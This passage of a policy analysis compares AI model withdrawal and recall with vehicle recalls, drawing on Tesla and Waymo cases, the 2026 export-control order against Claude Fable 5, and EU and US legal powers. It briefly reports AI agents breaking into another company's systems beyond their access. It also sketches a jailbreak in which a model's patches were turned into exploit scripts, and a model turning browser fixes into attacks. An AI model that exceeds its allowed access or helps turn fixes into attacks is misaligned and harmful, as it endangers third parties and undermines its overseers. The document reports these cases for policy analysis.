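Because releasing a model's weights is irreversible, a developer can also first offer the model only on its own servers or to selected testers, and publish the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released the weights only after vetted security partners had spent two weeks evaluating the model.

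Two weeks is not long, given that OpenAI needed nearly eight weeks to understand what its own agents were doing on its network. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, lists a report published on 29 October in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

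The finding doesn't prove that the evaluation failed, because the partners may have noticed the ability or used the two weeks to strengthen their own defences. But it is a problem for coordinated disclosure in ordinary software. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can reveal the flaw before the corrected browser reaches users. Anthropic waits after a patch before publishing the full technical details, but this delay protects users less if a cheap model can work out those details from the patch.

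A staged release is most useful if the developer decides beforehand which results would make it keep the weights private. Otherwise the delay gives defenders some warning but doesn't prevent a dangerous release.

### How long a withdrawal keeps a capability scarce

Withdrawing a hosted model because it is dangerously capable helps only until an open-weight model can do the same things. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. A stricter test, which required the open-weight model to score higher, gave a lag of six months.

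Epoch thinks these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise for the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models.

AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months in most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. Because the two groups use different tests, Epoch's higher figure doesn't show that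 the gap has widened again.

If the lag is L months and a developer withdraws a hosted model t months after releasing it, the withdrawal keeps the capability scarce for about L − t months, or not at all if t is greater than L.

| Developer withdraws the model | Capability stays scarce if the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 4 months | 7 months |
| After 2 months | 2 months | 5 months |
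| After 5 months | No time | 2 months |

By this estimate, if a developer takes five months to investigate a dangerous capability, an equivalent model may already be available for download by the time it withdraws its own. The equivalent may also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

The calculation assumes that the next few months will resemble the last few. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models, although it was probably the best open-weight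 model when it came out. If open-weight developers train their models partly on hosted models' answers, withdrawing a hosted model might also slow those developers down.

Even a few months before an open-weight equivalent arrives can be valuable if defenders use them. AISI calls this period "preparation time", in which organisations with access to the best closed models can find and fix their own weaknesses. That is a reason to restrict a dangerous model to vetted defenders rather than switch it off for everyone. Withdrawing a model achieves little if nobody fixes anything in that time.

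The lag matters much less when a developer withdraws a model for how it behaves rather than for what it can do. GPT-4o's problem was that it flattered users, so withdrawing it could protect them even if equally capable models were already available, provided that they didn't move to something worse.

### What owners can repair for themselves

When a developer releases a model openly, some of the power it gives up passes to the people who own copies. An owner who finds a flaw can investigate it, fine-tune the model, add a filter and test the result without waiting for the developer to agree that the flaw matters. The developer also can't change or retire a copy that someone has built a business on. AISI uses open weights in some of its own safety research, though it also warns about the risks of open release.

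Hugging Face's investigation in July shows why defenders value this independence. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had to give a model real attack commands to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried hosted models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reported that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Staff switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and did in hours what would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company.

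Hugging Face added that this was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and vet it before an attack. Developers of hosted models could instead exempt investigators from some safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic already ask organisations to register for access to their strongest cyber capabilities. But an organisation may not have time to register during an attack, and its access would still depend on the supplier and the supplier's government.

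Openness also helps outsiders find flaws. Thiel could find the abuse images in LAION-5B because LAION had published the dataset. LAION argues that people can't check the datasets behind closed models, or those behind many open-weight models, whose developers release the weights but not the data. But publishing LAION-5B also put copies beyond LAION's control. A company that kept such a dataset private could clean every copy, but it might never learn that the dataset contained abuse images.

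The dispute is sharpest over models that are good at attacking computers. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated and thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

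Both can be right about different organisations. Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, while many hospitals depend on suppliers and old equipment. Such a hospital would gain little from downloading GLM-5.3, but it could still be harmed by an attack that someone else built with it. Nobody has measured whether open-weight models help stop more attacks than they make possible.

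Whether to withhold a model's weights also depends on which models are already available. If several open-weight models can find the same security holes, withholding another adds little protection and deprives owners of a model they could correct. The decision matters more for the first model to cross a dangerous threshold, but its weights may already be public by the time somebody shows that it has crossed one.

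## What recalls achieve in other industries

Carmakers also have to correct products they have already sold, and US law sets out how. A recall can mean taking a product back, disabling it or correcting it where it is. Tesla and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, have carried out some very large recalls just by sending new software to the cars. These recalls are the closest thing to repairing an AI model after release. The official records show how many cars got the new software, but are much less clear about whether it worked.

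### The steps of a recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls in the United States. The procedure has six parts.

1. The law defines what counts as a defect. NHTSA looks for one that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, so a fault that is merely annoying doesn't qualify.
2. A company that finds such a defect has to notify NHTSA and start a recall. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, quotes an NHTSA official reminding the company of this duty after it sent out an earlier safety update without a recall. The company normally has to notify owners as well.
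3. NHTSA can demand answers. When it questioned Tesla about its Cybercab taxi in September 2026, it warned of penalties of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*. Lieu has pointed out that federal agencies can also order unsafe cars off the market.
4. The company provides a remedy free of charge.
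5. Every quarter, the company reports how many of the recalled vehicles it has corrected. It counts separately those whose owners it could not reach and those that owners have scrapped, lost to theft or exported.
6. If the remedy seems not to work, NHTSA can investigate it. It calls this a recall query.

A company can file a recall before it has a complete remedy. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described a fault that could make its taxis slow for a flooded lane but not stop. Waymo had already tightened its weather limits and updated its maps in every affected car. NHTSA accepted these changes as an interim remedy and told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

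### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside about half, for example because there was too little data or the other driver was at fault. That left 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the car had a frontal collision that an attentive driver had time to avoid or soften. In another 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and apparently involved misuse that Tesla could have foreseen.

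None of this required a part to fail. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot led drivers to trust it too much and did too little to keep their attention on the road. The agency began discussing its concerns with Tesla on 16 October 2023. On 12 December, more than two years after the first investigation opened, Tesla filed recall 23V-838 for 2,031,220 cars, describing the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

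Tesla sent the remedy over the air, as Teslarati reported. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists its five parts:

- an option to turn on Autopilot with a single pull, which makes the car slow down more noticeably if the driver overrides the steering by accident
- stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic controls off the highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
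- a one-week suspension for drivers who ignore warnings too often
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened recall query RQ24009 into whether the remedy for recall 23V838 was enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites, as one reason for the query, 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. These included all three types of crash that investigators had found before.

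NHTSA also had doubts about the remedy's design. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows activation, so NHTSA wanted to know how permanent the remedy was.

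Even a remedy that prevented half of all crashes would leave the other half, so the 20 crashes don't show that this one failed. To measure its effect, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles people had driven each week with Autopilot on, in cars with and without the update. Suppose those figures gave 10 crashes per 100 million miles without the remedy and 7 with it. The remedy would seem to prevent 30% of crashes, although NHTSA would have to allow for differences in weather and in how people used the two groups of cars. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had ever estimated how many crashes parts of the remedy would prevent.

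In August 2024, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla an extra week or two to answer one of its questions. More than two and a half years after the recall query began, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the remedy was adequate. Recall queries can be shorter. NHTSA opened the one in its *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025) in June 2025 and closed it that December.

The safeguards apparently still have gaps that let drivers stop paying attention. *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı* (2026) reports, in Turkish, on a letter in which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited 43 videos, found by NBC News, of people who seemed to be asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos were from 2026. They can't show how common this is, and some may involve Full Self-Driving, a more advanced Tesla system.

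### How many cars get corrected

Tesla had installed the Autopilot remedy on 89.7% of the recalled cars by the first quarterly report and on 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Another Tesla software recall, for cars that might not detect an unlatched hood, reached a slightly higher share, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

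Tesla has been much slower to fix physical parts. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026) covers an air bag that may tear as it inflates, and *Recall Quarterly Report 25V172* (2026) covers a horn pad that may stop the horn from sounding.

| Tesla recall | Cars recalled | Corrected by fifth quarterly report | Corrected by latest report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot controls (software) | 2,031,220 | 98.4% | 98.8% |
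| Unlatched hood (software) | 1,849,638 | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Air bag | 487 | 70% | 75% |
| Horn pad | 91 | 73% | 73% |

These records cover one carmaker, and the two physical recalls are tiny, so the figures aren't industry averages. But the gap is about what you would expect when one remedy is delivered automatically and the other needs somebody to fit a part. Even for a dangerous air bag, one in four cars had still not been fixed after six quarters.

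A high completion rate can also overstate how widely a remedy is used. A Tesla counts as corrected once it has the software, even if the driver never turns on the single-pull option. If only 10% of drivers turned it on, that part of the remedy would be in use in 10% of the cars, not 98.8%. NHTSA evidently saw this problem, because it asked Tesla for weekly counts of cars with the option on and off.

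### Driverless taxis and school buses

Waymo owns all its taxis, so it can apply a fix to every one without asking anyone's permission. Its recall over school buses is therefore a good test of what a recall achieves when it reaches every vehicle.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of a flaw in its taxi software. The software already had a feature meant to stop taxis from blocking buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' behaviour differently, and this change interacted badly with the existing feature. A taxi that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. On 22 September, Waymo's own monitoring detected what turned out to be the first known case. Engineers identified the problem in October and had corrected all 3,067 affected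 systems by 17 November.

Waymo decided to call this a recall only on 2 December, after the repair, so the recall didn't cause it. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, which may have sped up the repair. The recall put on the public record a description of the fault and a date by which Waymo said it had corrected every taxi. Outsiders could check whether taxis were still passing school buses after that date.

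Austin's school district told CBS News in December 2025 (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*) that Waymo had received a 20th citation after saying it had fixed the software fault. NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026, noting that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy was supposedly complete. Nobody has yet established whether the original fault remained or a different one caused the same behaviour.

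Waymo says it has significantly improved the taxis' behaviour and has had no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If so, later changes may have worked where the first update didn't. But a taxi is cited only when somebody catches the violation, so having no citations is weaker evidence than a test would be.

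NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo taxis drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some improvements. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, it had installed new software on all the recalled vehicles that could drive themselves.

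In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three of the taxis had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed another recall on 19 November and was still working on a remedy. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

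In both freeway cases, the restriction was the dependable measure. A taxi that never uses a freeway can't drive into a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software. But its trips are slower and it may have fewer customers, much as an AI agent is less useful without its tools.

Remedies for more ordinary defects can fail too. In the two weeks before the school-bus query, NHTSA opened two more queries. One followed complaints that rear-view cameras in some Ford pickups still froze after a software update. The other concerned loose hardware in truck and bus battery packs. Manufacturers had repeatedly expanded their recalls over this defect, and some repaired vehicles had reportedly failed again.

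### Where the comparison with AI holds

Chris Parker, the Darden professor who compares AI incidents with product recalls, studies how the flow of information affects companies' decisions. He told Buie-Moltz that companies sometimes discover defects that neither customers nor regulators could see. Companies therefore need reasons to disclose and correct these defects, and credible consequences if they don't.

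The car cases support his argument about hidden defects. Waymo's monitoring caught the first school-bus event, which had not led to a citation, and only Waymo could connect it to a change in its code. OpenAI was in much the same position when its agents began using an internal package service to reach the internet.

They also support his point about incentives. While Tesla was preparing and carrying out the Autopilot recall, it released other updates meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes. NHTSA had already raised these problems, but Tesla left the updates out of the recall, and NHTSA asked why. A company may simply want to release a useful improvement quickly, but leaving a repair out of a recall also lets it avoid calling the problem a defect and having a regulator check the result. An AI developer that quietly updates a filter gets the same advantages.

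The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that the threat of consequences gets companies to act. Tesla filed its recall eight weeks after NHTSA began presenting its concerns, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide after one state banned it from them. Either company might have acted anyway. But in both cases somebody outside the company had the authority to penalize inaction, which a researcher reporting a jailbreak doesn't have.

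An AI recall also wouldn't have to wait for a complete fix. Waymo's flooded-road filing shows that a regulator can accept a temporary restriction and still require the company to explain what comes next. A similar rule for prompt injection could require a developer to cut off an agent's access to payments, report how many users had received the change, and later provide a better remedy. If the developer never found one, the restriction would at least be in place and on record.

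### Where the comparison strains

The comparison is weakest for defects that cannot be fixed by replacing a part. Buie-Moltz concedes that a mechanic can usually identify and replace a car component, while an AI system may behave differently depending on its instructions and surroundings. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into power-steering failures in about 376,000 Tesla cars after the company had sent them a remote fix. That fix was also software, but it addressed irregular voltage and strain on particular circuit boards. The Autopilot remedy had to change how two million people behave, and the school-bus remedy had to work at every bus stop a taxi might encounter.

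A second difficulty is that some defects depend on how people use the product. NHTSA treated preventing foreseeable misuse as Tesla's responsibility, which is a useful precedent for AI because developers can foresee jailbreaks. However, unlike most inattentive drivers, someone writing a jailbreak is trying to defeat the safeguards. The closest parallel is a driver who covers the camera, and NHTSA could find no improvement in how soon the warnings began in that case.

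How a product is used also affects whether a flaw is serious enough to recall. Cars using Tesla's "actually smart summon" feature, which lets owners move a parked car with a phone, had hit gates, garage doors and other cars. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2026 because the incidents were rare and minor and Tesla had sent out fixes, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The agency added that closing the investigation did not rule out a defect. A chatbot can give one person a bad recipe and another instructions for a weapon, so a regulator would find it hard to assign a single level of risk to the whole product.

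Unlike a replacement air bag, a software remedy can also change after a company installs it. Tesla could adjust its driver monitoring again in the next update, and an update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault. Waymo wants more discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that companies keep updating, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. For an AI model, it would make sense to repeat the test of a remedy whenever the developer releases a new version, because the earlier test covered only the old one.

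The comparison fails most completely when nobody can trace the units. NHTSA asked Tesla to list every car by its identification number, with the dates on which Tesla sent the remedy and the car installed it. An open-weight model has no such list, nor a register of owners to notify. Its developer could count downloads of a corrected version but couldn't calculate a completion rate, because nobody knows how many copies of the old one are in use. Counting downloads of the old version wouldn't give that number, since one person may have downloaded it ten times and another may have shared a single download with a thousand colleagues.

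### What a recall could achieve for a model

Effectiveness and reach show how differently the same remedy can perform. The entries for cars below come from the recalls above.

| Product | Reach | Effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla with a faulty air bag | 75% after six quarters | Probably high once the part is replaced |
| Tesla with Autopilot | 98.8% | Unsettled |
| Waymo taxi near school buses | All affected taxis | Incomplete at first |
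| Hosted AI model | Every copy the developer runs | Often partial |
| Open-weight AI model | Unknown, and probably lowest among people who mean harm | Often partial, and owners can undo it |

Some invented figures illustrate the difference. If a new air bag prevents 95% of the harm from the old one and reaches 75% of the affected cars, all equally risky, the recall prevents about 71% of the harm. A new safeguard on a hosted model might reach every user but prevent only 40% of the harm. If the same safeguard were released for an open-weight model, and the owners who installed it would otherwise have caused 10% of the harm, it would prevent 4% of the total.

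Better notices and reminders could raise the figure for the air bag to at most 95%, but they would not change the figure for the hosted model. On the open-weight model, even a perfect safeguard would prevent only 10% of the harm, because the owners who would cause the rest don't install it.

A regulator that copied vehicle recalls for AI would therefore have to change what it measures. The completion rate is useful for air bags because it shows how many people are still at risk. For a hosted model, it would be close to 100% almost immediately, even if the remedy did nothing. The recall query would be far more useful, particularly if the regulator set a date for the retest when it accepted the remedy. NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's school-bus update almost a year after the company finished installing it, but a tester could check a hosted model on the day the developer announced the fix.

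## Who can order an AI model restricted or withdrawn

US law lets NHTSA require a carmaker to report a defect, offer a remedy and account for the results. Congress has given no agency a similar power over AI models, so when the federal government wanted a model taken offline in June 2026, it used export controls. European Union law lets officials have a model withdrawn, but by early December 2026 they had only requested information from the two companies behind the summer's break-ins.

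### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model and gave no details of the security concern. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

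The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic showed the report to Moussouris, a bug-bounty expert, who describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable and two other Anthropic models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable fixed code that it had refused to review, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches. Fortune (2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use a request for fixes to look for weaknesses.

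Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the order did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

The government described a much more serious flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious the flaw was, though Anthropic chose the only outside expert known to have read the report. The evidence doesn't settle whether the company refused a reasonable request.

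Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, later told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Kessler said the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, did not have to formally review the order, and S&P Global (2026) reports that they did not.

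### Is answering a prompt an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

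Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the government's authority plausible, but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's text and casts more doubt on that authority. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

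Even if the models are a controlled technology, Commerce has to show that using them is an export. Under its rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreigner Fable's weights would fit this rule well. But users receive only answers, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover.

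The government could reply that a foreign lab can distill a model, meaning it sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can also, with a lot of work, recover an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releases to foreigners don't cover the running version. Rozenshtein suggests that the answers themselves might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. That theory fits the government's worry better, but the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

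No court has decided the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The case ended after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so Commerce could try the same method again.

### What changed before access returned

On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

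By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it calls a classifier, to catch the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, or about one failure in 1,000 attempts, but Anthropic's post only supports a rate of less than one in 100.

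The classifier may have prevented almost no harm, despite the two impressive-sounding figures. When it blocks a request, Anthropic sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the company says could find the same flaws. An attacker might therefore get much the same help from Opus. Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but it also says that the classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, which is roughly what she predicted.

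There is little evidence that anyone outside Anthropic checked the fix. Anthropic writes that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's summary rather than a test report, and it gives no figures for variants of the technique. If government testers thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, either the order was unnecessary or their tests didn't measure what had worried the government.

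The order did get the government more information, because Anthropic promised it earlier access to powerful models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and a chance to test new safeguards. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Anthropic now has reporting duties that its competitors may not have, and officials negotiated the terms while its best models were offline.

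### What the European Union can order

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a specific power to order general-purpose AI models restricted or withdrawn. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models and has been able to enforce the rules on them since 2 August 2026.

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure aiming to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. For a hosted model the two are almost the same, because a developer that turns off its servers does both. For an open-weight model they differ greatly, because users have their own copies. Since a recall measure only has to aim at its result, a developer that asked everyone to delete their copies might meet the definition even if nobody did. Strictly, both definitions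 apply to AI systems, not to models, and nobody has yet tested how they apply to models.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out what the Commission can ask of a model's provider, "where necessary and appropriate":

- comply with its duties under the Act
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
- restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it

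These are called requests in the Act, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office can talk to the provider before the Commission requests anything, and the Commission can make the provider's promises from those talks binding. Providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety rules, according to the recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Those rules normally entitle a company to written reasons and, except in an emergency, at least ten working days to respond before a decision. In June, Anthropic received neither written reasons nor ten working days to respond.

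Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice that sets deadlines for a first report, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Article 73 sets similar deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but EU lawmakers have postponed the main duties for those systems. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 83*, national authorities will be able to restrict or recall a high-risk system even for paperwork faults that remain uncorrected.

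So far the Commission has used its powers to ask questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews, by mid-October the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

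Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) adds that the Commission learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen said this was because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting deadline can't help with an incident the developer hasn't noticed, and OpenAI didn't notice for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

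In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mainly with transparency. Both make the largest developers tell a state office about certain incidents.

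| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Can the recipient order a repair? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes, through the Commission |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |

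California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents that break into another company and hurt nobody may fall outside all of these categories. The state could still learn of a danger from large developers, which must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

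California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that fails to report. These penalties give a company a reason to report a flaw but not to fix it. To get flaws fixed, the state's attorney general has turned to older law. His suit against OpenAI asks for an injunction, which could require the company to change how it tests its models. Getting an injunction would take far longer than sending a letter from the Commerce Department, but OpenAI would get to dispute the facts first.

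### What Congress might add

Three proposals would create a clearer federal power.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Remedy | Latest known stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | Slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Senate draft | The government judges a model unsafe | Undecided | Block on release | Under negotiation in mid-September |
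| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Harm on the scale of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A court | Court order | Draft |

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that under the Kill Switch Act, a company could owe up to $2 million a day for lacking the required off switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. How severe these penalties are depends on the company's revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would have to defy an order for at least 75 days before it owed $1.5 billion, the most the EU could fine it at 3% of that revenue. Even one day's penalty could ruin a small developer, though the bill's revenue threshold is meant to exclude them.

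The Senate draft would let the government act earlier, by blocking a model's release. It would also require developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which recounts reporting by Reuters. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

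The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If it overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and Congress did not replace their reporting requirements, the government could gain the power to block a model but lose one of the ways it learns that a model is dangerous.

Anthropic's proposal sets a threshold five times the House bill's for deaths and ten times for damage, although it also counts serious injuries. It also gives the decision to a judge. This would make an order like the one in June much harder to issue, which is in Anthropic's interest. But the company said on the night of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

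### Objections to the power, and replies

Klaassen and Frazier worry about who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and on what grounds. The June order illustrates all three problems, though it rested on a different law. A cabinet secretary sent it without formal review by other departments. It was aimed at foreigners but cut off everyone, and it gave Anthropic no explanation of what was wrong.

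For this reason, Lieu wants Congress to write the rules, and his bill names the person who decides. But according to Roll Call, the bill leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the same department, to work out which companies, models and incidents are covered. One argument for this is that any figure Congress picks may soon be out of date. Still, much of what Klaassen and Frazier want settled would depend on the agency's rules.

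Political motives are a harder problem. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. The defence secretary, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order. That doesn't prove that officials were punishing the company, but outsiders couldn't rule it out because the order came in a private letter without stated reasons. Shortly before the order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that the government should be able to block a model after a third-party assessment, with protection against favouritism. Publishing the test and applying it to every comparable model would provide some of that protection.

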